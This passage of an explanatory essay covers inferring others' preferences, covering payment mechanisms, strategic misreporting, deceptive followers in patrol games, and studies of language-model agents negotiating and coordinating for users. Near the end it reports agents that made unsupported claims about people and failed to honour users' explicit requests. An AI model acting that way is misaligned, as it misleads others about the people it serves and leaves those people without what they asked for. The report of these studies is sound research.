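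With several goods, people can also lie about which ones they like, and the best lie depends on what the other person reports. For two people trading private goods, Kıbrıs describes equilibria in which both falsely report linear utilities and still end up with essentially the division that a competitive market would have produced from their true preferences. Anyone who took those reports at face value would be wrong about both people's preferences, even though the goods were divided well.

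### Paying for the truth

Payments can remove the reason to exaggerate. Suppose Thai food is worth £4 more to Joan than French, and French is worth £6 more to Dan than Thai. An organiser picks the restaurant with the higher reported total, and whoever changes the decision pays the organiser what the other person loses by it. They go to the French restaurant and Dan pays £4. If French food had been worth only £3 extra to him, he could still have got it by exaggerating, but he would have paid £4 for a £3 gain. The money has to go to the organiser, because if Joan received it, she would have a reason to overstate her loss.

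This scheme, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, works because each restaurant's value to Dan depends only on Dan's own tastes. In *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001) studied cases where one person's private information also affects what the options are worth to others. They proved that if this information has several dimensions, a mechanism can achieve both honest reports and efficient decisions only in exceptional cases.

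Mezzetti (2003), in *Auction Design with Interdependent Valuations*, gives a simple example of the difficulty. Two firms want to drill on a tract of land, and only firm 1 knows how much oil it holds. If the amount is θ, the tract is worth 2θ to firm 1 and 4θ − 2 to firm 2, so firm 2 should have it when θ is above 1. At θ = 1.5, firm 1 will give up the tract only for a payment of at least 3. But if the organiser offers 3, firm 1 will also claim that θ is 1.5 when it is really 0.5 and the tract is worth only 1 to it. No payment based on firm 1's report alone can prevent this, because the amount of oil matters more to firm 2 than to firm 1. Such failures are normal when there are several kinds of information.

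Mezzetti's solution is to delay payment until the profit is known. If firm 2 gets the tract, it drills and reports its profit, and the organiser pays firm 1 the same amount. When θ is 1.5, firm 1 receives 4 for telling the truth, more than the 3 it could earn by drilling. When θ is 0.5, claiming 1.5 would bring firm 1 nothing, because firm 2 would make no profit. Firm 2's own payment doesn't depend on its profit report, so it has no reason to lie, but it also has no reason to report carefully.

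Concern also makes one person's information matter to another. If Joan cares about Dan, the French restaurant's value to her depends partly on how much he enjoys French food. Simple concern is one of the exceptional cases, because Dan's enjoyment matters to Joan in the same proportion at every restaurant. Suppose that each puts a weight of 0.5 on the other's private satisfaction, and neither cares how much money the other receives. The organiser can then pay Dan an amount equal to half the satisfaction Joan reports, whereas a selfish Dan would need the full amount. Dan already cares about the other half, so he wants whatever gives the two of them the most satisfaction in total, and he does best by reporting honestly.

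### What a caring speaker reports

The organiser in this scheme has to ask for private satisfaction. If Joan asks Dan how good each restaurant would be for him, he can sincerely answer with either his private satisfaction or his overall utility. Suppose his private satisfactions are 3 for Thai and 2 for French, and he wrongly believes Joan's are 1 and 4. With a weight of 0.5 on her satisfaction, his overall utility is 3.5 for Thai and 4 for French, so he sincerely says he would prefer French.

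Joan knows what she likes but not how much private satisfaction Dan gets, and his answer mixes that satisfaction with a mistaken guess about her. To work it out, she would have to know his concern weight and what he believed about her. If their beliefs about each other are correct and both report overall utility, she needs only his concern weight and can do the same subtraction as Romeo with the happiness gauges. It's simpler to ask "How much would you enjoy the food if I weren't there?", since Dan can answer without knowing anything about Joan.

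A partner who cares about the listener may still not answer honestly. Suppose that Joan (person 1) will choose the restaurant with the highest v1 + a·v2. Dan would like her to choose the one with the highest v2 + b·v1, which is the same as maximising v1 + v2/b. If both weights are 0.5, Joan counts a unit of his satisfaction as half a unit of hers, while he would like her to count it as two, so he has a reason to exaggerate how much he enjoys things. Their aims would match only if ab = 1, but ab must be below 1 for the couple's utilities to be well-behaved, so Dan still wants his satisfaction to get more weight than Joan gives it. Greater concern narrows this gap and should make what they tell each other more informative.

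People often do the opposite and play down their own wishes. In this model, that makes sense only if they think the listener would otherwise give those wishes too much weight.

### Proof instead of talk

If Dan could prove how many hours he needed, the vagueness would disappear. If he needed all 10 hours, he would prove it. Joan would then assume that a silent Dan needed less than 10, so if he needed 9 he would want to prove that too, and so on down until she took silence to mean that he needed no help. Economists call this unravelling. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and this kind of proof as two extremes, and places lies that carry some penalty between them.

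Being able to prove things can leave a speaker worse off. If Dan needs only one hour, he gets 1.5 by saying "a little" when he can't prove his need, but only 1 when he can. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds that, in some equilibria, a speaker who can disclose evidence does worse than one who can't.

Unravelling also stops if the proof reveals something else that the other side could exploit. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, adapt an example from research on war. Country 1 proposes a division of some territory, and country 2 either accepts or fights. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong. Suppose the territory is worth 1, country 2 wins 70% of the time with a strong army and 30% with a weak one, and war does 0.1 of damage to each side. A strong country 2 then expects 0.6 from war and a weak one 0.2. If country 1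 thinks there is only a 20% chance that the army is strong, its best offer is 0.2. A strong country 2 rejects this offer and fights, which does a total of 0.2 of damage to the two sides.

Inspectors could confirm that country 2's army is strong, but they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack, so country 2 keeps them out. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure, in which country 2 commits to admitting the inspectors only if country 1 has committed to leaving the weak point alone and offering country 2, say, 0.7 if its army is strong. A strong country 2 then gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and country 1 keeps 0.3 instead of the 0.2 it could expect from war with a strong opponent.

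There is a proof that if agents can make their commitments and disclosures depend on each other's, any achievable outcome, including any efficient one, can be an equilibrium, provided that it gives each agent at least as much as it could get while the others punished it. The agents can be computer programs that run each other to check whether the other will disclose and cooperate. To keep the programs from running each other forever, each one cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, which leaves it slightly exploitable.

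In practice, an agent would have to show that the code it shares controls its behaviour. Sharing the code might also reveal the private information before the other side had committed to anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to leak something. They say that neither human institutions nor AI systems at the time of their paper were transparent enough for this. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also questions whether revealing source code is practical. By contrast, *Conditional Recall* (2025) proposes running AI agents on secure hardware that lets them verifiably forget information, so that two parties could reveal what a deal is worth to them, knowing that neither would remember it if the talks failed.

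### Acting a part

A partner can deceive through behaviour without saying anything. The simulated poacher in Lobéké never tried to mislead the rangers, but *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) shows why a real poacher might.

In one example, rangers patrol one of two areas and a poacher picks one. The poacher loses 1 if the rangers are in that area. Otherwise, a type-A poacher gets 3 in area 1 and 1/3 in area 2, and a type-B poacher gets 1 in either. The rangers consider the types equally likely. Against type A, they should patrol area 1 three quarters of the time, which gives them 0.5 on average and the poacher 0. Against type B, they should split their time evenly, which gives them 0 on average.

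A type-A poacher can make the rangers divide their time evenly by always responding as type B would. He then poaches in area 1 and gets a payoff of 3 half the time and −1 the other half, for an average of 1. The rangers get 0 whichever type they face, and can't tell the two types apart.

The rangers can protect themselves by making it unattractive to pretend to be type B. If a poacher behaves like type B, they patrol area 1 very slightly more than half the time, which sends a real type B to area 2. This lowers their average payoff against a real type B by about 0.005. An impostor would also have to go to area 2, where he would average −1/3, so he does better by behaving honestly, which gets him 0. The rangers' overall average payoff rises from 0 to about 0.25.

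Finding the best policy of this kind is much harder in larger games. Gan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can closely approximate the best policy in general. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) examines which payoffs a follower should fake.

Pretending to have different preferences can benefit both players. Gan and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. The leader moves first and expects the follower to defect whatever happens, so the leader defects too. Suppose instead that the follower acts as if mutual cooperation were worth 1 to him, more than he could get by defecting. The leader then feels safe enough to cooperate, and the follower has to cooperate to keep up the pretence. Both get −1 instead of −2, even though the leader is wrong about what the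 follower wants.

### Language models in negotiations

Language models can both state preferences and interpret other people's statements of them. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested what models do when they know what the other side wants. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. Each copy had its own randomly drawn weights for the terms. In some conditions, the prompt gave one or both copies a truthful ranking of the other's priorities. The researchers ran 100 negotiations per condition and scored each side from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal deal).

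| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer by 0.069 and seems to have hurt the seller by 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, but the seller's loss is less than twice its standard error and could be due to chance.

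By the middle of a negotiation, more than 70% of what informed buyers wrote about the seller's priorities in their reasoning was correct, and even uninformed models did better than chance. But sellers tended to concede without asking for anything in return. When the two sides preferred different options for terms such as the model being sold or the warranty, buyers got their way in 63% to 91% of cases, and sellers who gave in on the model or interior didn't get a noticeably higher price. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

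Cosentino and colleagues also made the models name something to give and something to ask for before each offer. When both sides were informed, this step raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20% and made the deals no more efficient. The information itself did make deals more efficient, cutting the average distance from the nearest Pareto optimal deal from 0.084 to 0.053 in the same experiment. Cosentino and colleagues reasonably count the sellers' generosity as a failure, since a seller is supposed to get a good price for its owner. When two agents are trying to cooperate, using knowledge of a partner to accommodate it is less of a problem, as long as the knowledge is accurate and both agents do it.

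In *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) had models work out the other parties' preferences from what they said and offered. GPT-4.1 played all six parties, which had 24 rounds to agree on five issues in the construction of a sports facility. Only three of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to everyone.

The method keeps a list of hypotheses about each party's preferences and updates the probability of each one after every round. A language model turns each statement into a simple signal, such as "this issue is important". The method assumes that, under a given hypothesis, the chance of a party saying this equals the issue's share of the total weight. So the statement favours a hypothesis that gives the issue half the weight over one that gives it a tenth, by 5 to 1. Offers also count as evidence, because the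 method assumes that parties start with high demands and gradually concede.

| How the parties estimated preferences | All six agreed | At least five agreed, including both with a veto |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit estimates | 37% | 76% |
| Language model guessed the scores directly | 32% | 69% |
| Offers only | 56% | 92% |
| Offers and statements | 62% | 89% |

Each row summarises 500 negotiations. Most of the improvement over having no explicit estimates came from the offers. Adding statements made full agreement more common but partial agreement slightly less common. When only the party leading the talks made estimates, statements made almost no difference to full agreement (46% against 45%). Statements reduced the leader's average squared error from 189 to 159, but made its estimates of the mayor's preferences worse. The language model's direct guesses had an average error of 163, almost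 as low, but led to the fewest agreements. Konishi and colleagues suggest that their method did better because its errors were more evenly spread across the parties.

Both experiments used models from 2025, and newer ones may bargain better. Neither tested what happens when a partner lies. Cosentino and colleagues supplied true rankings, and Konishi and colleagues assumed that statements were broadly truthful. They propose giving less weight to a party whose statements don't match its offers. That would catch a careless liar, but a party that bluffed consistently would pass. The method would then count its statements and offers as separate evidence for the same false preference.

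## What goes wrong when agents coordinate on inferred preferences

A partner who bluffs consistently can fool a method that learns preferences. Agents can also go wrong when everyone is honest and the inferred preferences fit everything that has happened so far.

### When the learner changes its own behaviour

Suppose Row and Column have played the prisoner's dilemma a thousand times, and both have always cooperated. Each gets 1 a round from mutual cooperation, 1.5 from defecting against a cooperator and 0 from mutual defection. Row concludes that Column will cooperate no matter what Row does, and plans to defect for the next ten rounds, expecting 15 in total. But Column has been copying Row's last move, so Row gets 1.5 in the first round and nothing in the other nine. Cooperating would have earned Row 10.

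Row's model fitted all thousand rounds but failed when Row first defected, because the record contained nothing about how Column responds to defection.

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) study a general version of this problem in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*. A mediator recommends actions to a group, much as a navigation app recommends routes to drivers, and learns what to recommend from records of an expert mediator. The value gap is the most that anyone loses when everyone follows the learned recommendations instead of the expert's. Regret is the most that anyone could gain by ignoring a mediator's recommendations while the others follow them. The regret gap is the learned mediator's regret minus the expert's.

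The value gap and the regret gap can be very different. Suppose a program learns Column's part from the thousand rounds. Those rounds contain only cooperation, so the program always cooperates. If Row cooperates too, both players get what they got before, and the value gap is zero. But Row can now gain 0.5 per round by defecting, or 5 over ten rounds. Against the real Column, Row could gain only 0.5, by defecting in the last round. The regret gap is therefore 4.5 over ten rounds and 49.5 over a hundred.

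Tang and colleagues prove that in some games a learner can match the expert's record exactly and still have a regret gap that grows in proportion to the length of the game. More records of the same kind don't help, because a deviation leads to situations that the expert's play never reached. Estimating rewards instead of copying actions doesn't solve the problem either. The reward-based method they analyse has the same guarantee as copying, but only if the records cover every situation.

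If every situation makes up at least a fraction β of the record, copying keeps the regret gap to the order of

εuH/β,

where ε is the average copying error, u is the most that a single deviation can cost the expert, and H is the number of rounds. When the rarest situation makes up 1% of the record, dividing by β makes the bound a hundred times larger. Tang and colleagues remove this factor in two ways. Their first algorithm gives extra weight to the recorded situations that deviations would make common. Their second doesn't need the record to cover everything, because it asks the expert what to do in the situations that deviations lead to.

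Asking seems hard to avoid in general. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Equilibria from Data* that for any method that relies only on records, there is a game in which no number of records closes the gap, even if the learner knows exactly how actions lead from one situation to another. Tang and colleagues' second algorithm has to go through every possible deviation, and the number of these grows exponentially with the number of situations. Freihaut and colleagues' algorithms avoid this but may need many answers. To halve the remaining gap, the guarantee for one algorithm requires 16 times as many questions. The guarantee for the other requires 256 times as many, though that algorithm doesn't need a separate tool for computing best responses.

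Misjudging how a partner will respond does little damage in some games. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) shows that small copying errors lead to small gaps when each expert has a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the others do. The paper also shows that the outcome depends on what the learner copies. In one cooperative game, a learned pair of strategies visits each of three situations exactly as often as the experts do, but earns −1 a step, while the experts average ⅔.

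Few working systems address the problem. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) notes that most practical work relies on strong assumptions or covers only cooperative settings. In *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* (Xu, Parisini and Malikopoulos, 2025), a leader fits a model to the equilibria of a group of selfish team members, then uses it to choose incentives that bring them closer to the team's goal. If the new incentives differ greatly from the old ones, the leader should check how the members actually respond before relying on the model again.

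The expert in these studies answers honestly, but a partner might not. If Row asks what Column would do after a defection, Column has the same reason to say it would retaliate whether or not it actually would.

### The same payoffs, different equilibria

Two agents can also fail to coordinate even when both have learned the payoffs correctly. In the earlier game of Chicken, a driver gets 1.5 for going straight while the other swerves, 0.5 for swerving while the other goes straight, 1 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. Suppose two software agents, each driving for a different owner, know these payoffs. The game has two equilibria without randomising, and in each of them one driver goes straight and the other swerves. If each agent picks the equilibrium that is better for its owner, both go straight and crash.

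If the players are noisy, as Freihaut and Ramponi assume, Chicken with η = 1 has a single equilibrium, in which each player goes straight half the time. The players now agree about what to expect, but they crash in a quarter of their encounters and get 0.75 on average.

The drivers would do better if they could both see a coin toss and followed a rule that one goes straight on heads and the other on tails. They would never crash, and each would average 1. Neither would gain by breaking the rule, since the driver who is supposed to swerve would crash by going straight, and the other would get less by swerving too. This arrangement is called a correlated equilibrium. Tang and colleagues' mediator also aims to give recommendations that nobody gains by ignoring. Better estimates of the payoffs can't replace the coin, because both drivers already know the payoffs.

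### Counting concern twice

A coordinator acting for both partners avoids this clash, but has to decide how to combine what they want. Suppose it divides ten units between two people and maximises the sum of their overall utilities. Private satisfaction is again the logarithm of a person's own amount. Person 1 has a concern weight of 0.5 and person 2 is selfish, so U1 = v1 + 0.5·U2 and U2 = v2. The sum is

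U1 + U2 = v1 + 1.5·v2.

The coordinator gives person 1 four units and person 2 six. If it had added up only their private satisfactions, each would have got five. Person 2, the selfish partner, gets the extra unit because the coordinator counts person 2's satisfaction at full weight for person 2 and again at half weight for person 1.

A coordinator can accidentally count one person's concern for another twice. If it infers each person's utility from how they divide things when choosing alone, person 1's choices reveal v1 + 0.5·v2, which already includes person 1's concern for person 2.

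The same thing happens in larger groups. If each person puts their own weight, c, on each other person's overall utility, adding the overall utilities gives that person's private satisfaction a weight proportional to 1/(1 + c). When three siblings divide 100 units, and two have a c of 0.1 while the third has a c of 0.3, the third, who cares most about the others, gets 29.7 units and the other two get 35.1 each.

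This is arguably unfair to people who care about others, because it punishes altruism. If caring about others reduces what people get, they have a reason to care less or to hide it. For example, person 1 would do better by pretending to be selfish. The coordinator would then give each person five units, and person 1's overall utility, including concern for person 2, would rise from 2.28 to 2.41. A group that agrees to count everyone's interests is also like a coalition, and it seems wrong to give members' own interests less weight because they cared about the others before they joined.

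Defenders of adding overall utilities can reply that person 1 is better off when person 2 does well, so a unit given to person 2 helps two people. Ignoring this leaves out part of what person 1 wants. If the method rewards people for hiding their concern, the group should change its rules for making agreements, not its account of what people want.

The reply is somewhat persuasive, but it doesn't show that person 1 wants this division. If person 1 divided the units alone, they would keep 6.67 and give away 3.33. The coordinator gives away six because it is also trying to satisfy person 2, who wants all ten.

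*Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Mori, 2026) shows that a society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of private satisfactions if three conditions hold. First, the society defers to each person whenever a choice affects only that person. Second, it ranks risky options by their average utility, as its members do. Third, people's feelings about their own outcomes are separate from their feelings about other people's. Under these conditions, concern for others can influence the weights but can't count in its own right.

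A different principle, that a society's welfare measure should rise whenever anyone's overall utility rises, leads almost to the opposite conclusion. Mori reports Eden and Piacquadio's (2026) finding that under this principle, people's concerns about others determine the measure almost completely. The two principles conflict, so someone designing a coordinator can't settle the dispute by logic alone.

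Leaving out people's concern for each other can even lead a society to reject a change that every member prefers. Mori proposes setting the weights by taking the geometric mean of how all the members trade off one person's satisfaction against another's. In one of Mori's examples, the first of three people weighs everyone equally. The other two each give full weight to themselves and the first person, but only an eighth to each other. Mori's rule gives the first person a weight of 1 and the others ½ each. All three would prefer a change that lowers the first person's private satisfaction by 1.05 and raises each of the others' by 1. The first prefers it by 0.95 and the others by 0.075 each. But the weighted sum of private satisfaction falls by 0.05, so the society rejects the change.

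Mori's rule also disadvantages altruists. It requires everyone to care at least a little about others, so suppose person 2's weight on person 1 is ⅛. The rule then gives person 2, the less altruistic of the couple, 6.67 of the ten units, while adding the overall utilities would give person 2 only 5.71. Mori acknowledges a related worry, that a society using the rule inherits its members' prejudices and gives more weight to people with many friends.

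For a couple, a simpler policy avoids both problems if the units are comparable. The coordinator can give equal weight to each partner's private satisfaction and leave both free to give things away afterwards. If both concern weights are between 0 and 1, a change that both partners want can never lower the sum of their private satisfactions. Simon and colleagues defend the use of overall utility, but their model is compatible with this policy because they use overall utility to describe what each person wants, not to determine what is best for the group. The coordinator still has to learn each partner's private satisfaction, which joint choices often conceal.

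### When both partners defer

Suppose two partners are deciding whether to go out. Each would be 0.4 better off at home, but believes that the other would gain 1 by going out. With a concern weight of 0.5 on the other's private satisfaction, going out seems to be worth

0.5 × 1 − 0.4 = 0.1

to each of them, so both say yes. In fact, both lose 0.4 in private satisfaction. Their concern for each other makes the outing worse still, at −0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.6 each.

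Each then takes the outing as evidence of what the other enjoys. Suppose both start out 90% sure that the other would gain 1 from going out, and 10% sure that the other would lose 0.4. They also assume that the other considers only their own enjoyment and follows the noisy choice rule with η = 1. Under this rule, someone who enjoys going out says yes 73% of the time, and someone who doesn't says yes 40% of the time. Each yes therefore multiplies the odds that the other enjoys it by about 1.8. After five outings, both are more than 99% sure that the other enjoys going out.

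If each had understood that the other might be deferring, neither would have learned anything from these answers, because a partner who loved going out and one who was only being kind would both have said yes every time. To keep going out, each needs to be at least 86% sure that the other enjoys it, so some doubt at the start would have kept them at home.

The management scholar Jerry Harvey described a well-known case of this in *The Abilene Paradox* (1974). One hot afternoon in Texas, he and three family members drove 53 miles to Abilene for a bad dinner. When they got home, they discovered that none of them had wanted to go. His father-in-law had suggested the trip only because he thought the others might be bored. Harvey put much of the blame for such episodes on people's fear of being cut off from the group. The outing example shows that affection and a mistaken belief are enough to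 cause one, so an observer who sees only the trip can't tell whether people went out of fear or kindness.

Information cascades, which economists have studied since the early 1990s, are similar in one way. Suppose diners choose one after another between two restaurants, and each diner has a private tip that is right two times out of three. If the first two choose the Thai restaurant, a third whose tip favours the French one should still follow them, because their two choices together are stronger evidence than one tip. Everyone after that is in the same position, so the hundredth diner's choice adds no information.

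But diners in a cascade can work out that the later choices add little evidence, so they don't become more confident as the queue grows. A small piece of new information can then change their minds. The couple become harder to persuade because they treat every outing as new evidence.

Taking turns to decide wouldn't help them, since each would choose the outing for the other's sake. They need a way for one to stay at home without keeping the other in. They would have one if each could enjoy the evening just as much with friends. Both would then stay at home and discover their mistake. Romeo and Juliet are in this position when each chooses only their own dinner. The partners could also ask each other, "Would you want to go if I didn't mind either way?"

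### Misreading how a person chooses

Each member of the couple assumed the wrong model of how the other makes decisions. A helpful assistant can make a similar mistake about how a person teaches.

Suppose Dan is shopping for dinner and needs either rice alone or rice and limes, with equal probability. He puts one item in the basket, and an assistant then fetches anything else he needs. If he needs only rice, he picks up rice. If he needs both and isn't thinking about the assistant, he is equally likely to pick up either first. If he instead wants to teach the assistant, he picks up the limes first, because this shows that he needs both.

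When Dan picks up rice, an assistant that expects him to teach is certain that he doesn't need limes. One that doesn't expect teaching thinks there is a one in three chance that he does. Suppose that getting the shopping wrong costs 1 and asking Dan costs 0.1. The second assistant then asks whenever he picks up rice, and the first never asks. Their average losses are:

| | Assistant expects teaching | Assistant doesn't expect teaching |
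|---|---|---|
| Dan teaches | 0 | 0.05 |
| Dan doesn't teach | 0.25 | 0.075 |

An assistant that wrongly expects no teaching from Dan asks some unnecessary questions, but one that wrongly expects teaching forgets the limes a quarter of the time while being certain that it has got everything.

Milli and Dragan (2019) compared these two mistakes in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* and concluded that it is safer to assume the person isn't teaching. They found that this assumption could work better even with people who were trying to teach, because real people don't teach exactly as the model predicts.

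The result depends on whether the assistant can ask when it is unsure. If neither assistant could ask, both would leave out the limes whenever Dan picked up rice, and they would do equally well. An assistant that can ask doesn't have to commit to either model. In this example, it should ask about the limes unless it is more than 78% sure that Dan is teaching.

### Acting on several possible preferences

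An agent that knows it can't identify its partner's preferences still has to choose. Suppose Joan is choosing a restaurant for Dan and doesn't mind where they eat. Dan's private satisfaction is either 3 for Thai and 0 for French or the other way round, and Joan thinks the two cases are equally likely. He would get 2 from an Indian restaurant in either case, which is better than the 1.5 he would get on average if Joan guessed between Thai and French.

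If Joan asks Dan and he answers correctly, he gets 3. But Dan may defer to what he thinks Joan wants. If his answer is wrong a third of the time, he gets 2 on average, and asking is no better than choosing the Indian restaurant. So a plan that is fairly good under every possible preference can be better than acting on an unreliable answer. Similarly, the proposer in Clifton's ultimatum game could have avoided rejection by making an offer that both types of responder would accept.

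Often, though, no plan is good under every possibility. Take the two versions of Column in the prisoner's dilemma. With a concern weight of 0.5, Row gains 0.25 overall by cooperating with the original Column and loses 0.5 by cooperating with the altered one, who gets nothing from it. Three common rules give this advice:

- Choosing the action with the best worst case means defecting, because cooperating could cost Row 0.5.
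- Minimising the largest possible regret also means defecting. Row could miss out on 0.25 by defecting, but could lose 0.5 by cooperating.
- Maximising the average means cooperating if Row is more than two thirds sure that Column is the original one.

The first rule becomes useless if Row considers every payoff that fits Column's behaviour, since any action harms Column under some of them. Row can then choose an action only by comparing how bad the possible harms are, which depends on the limits Row has set on the payoffs. A cautious agent therefore still has to decide which preferences are too implausible to consider. Under the third rule, Row also has to assign probabilities to the remaining ones.

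Row could also ask whether Column gains anything when Row cooperates. The original Column benefits from truthfully saying yes, and the altered Column has nothing to gain by lying. If the two Columns are equally likely, Row would defect without an answer, so an honest one is worth 0.125 a round to Row on average. Finding out how much Column gains is harder, because Column may have a reason to exaggerate. With a concern weight of 0.5, Row should cooperate only if Column gains more than 1, so a Column who gains 0.6 would want to overstate it.

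An answer can also go out of date. If Dan says he prefers Thai food and Joan then finds a Thai restaurant an hour's drive away, his answer may no longer predict where he wants to eat. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that an agent should ask again before doing something its records don't cover. Asking is pointless if every plausible answer would lead to the same decision. Similarly, the rangers in the anti-poaching study chose informative patrols to learn things that could change their later plans.

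### AI agents working for different people

Conflicting preferences become a practical problem when people's AI agents have to share something on their behalf. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single coordinator that served every user with teams in which each agent served one user. They tested five models in 77 scenarios where users shared a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. Teams whose agents could message each other usually did worse than the coordinator.

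In the computing task, users described their jobs' deadlines and what would happen if the jobs weren't finished, but didn't say how much each job was worth, so agents had to infer the priorities. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value and the team achieved 30%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. Part of the reason was that many agents did nothing. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5's agents acted at some point, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did.

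In the code-merging task, the coordinator's order agreed with the true order of importance for 97% to 100% of the pairs of changes that it merged, compared with 19% to 49% for teams. The coordinator was a single agent that could infer what mattered most from everyone's requests, while each agent in a team started with only its own user's request. A shared ranking clearly helped. When Paliskara and colleagues told a team of Opus 5 agents the release manager's order of priorities, so that the agents didn't have to infer it, the team did slightly better than the coordinator.

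The clinic provides clearer evidence that agents can know what people need and still fail to provide it. When patients' details arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams missed some urgent patients' deadlines. In 80% of these cases, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. The Opus 5 teams' success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3% when agents were told to book urgent patients for the same day, act on information from relatives, and finish the booking before ending the call. The coordinator achieved 84.3% without these instructions.

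The group orders and bookings also tested whether agents would follow one user's explicit request, such as having only a side dish. The coordinator did so about twice as often as the teams. In 94% to 99% of completed team episodes, someone sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but it arrived in time in only 47% to 67%. The teams followed the request in 56% to 68% of the episodes where it arrived in time, and in 19% to 36% of the others.

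A finding more closely related to inference is that in 58% of the Opus 5 team episodes and 53% of the Sonnet 5 ones, an agent made a claim about a person that its information didn't support. Agents that treat such claims as evidence could spread a false belief about what someone wants, as the couple did with their outings. But Paliskara and colleagues used Opus 5 itself to identify the unsupported claims, without checking the results against human judgement, and they didn't show that the claims caused the teams' worse performance.

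Most users in the study stated what they wanted, and the agents mainly failed to read, share or act on it, so the study has little bearing on whether agents can work out a partner's hidden preferences. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages was one of the most effective remedies for the group orders and bookings. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 episodes with this rule, the agents respected the request in 73.1% of the reruns, compared with 45.5% without it.
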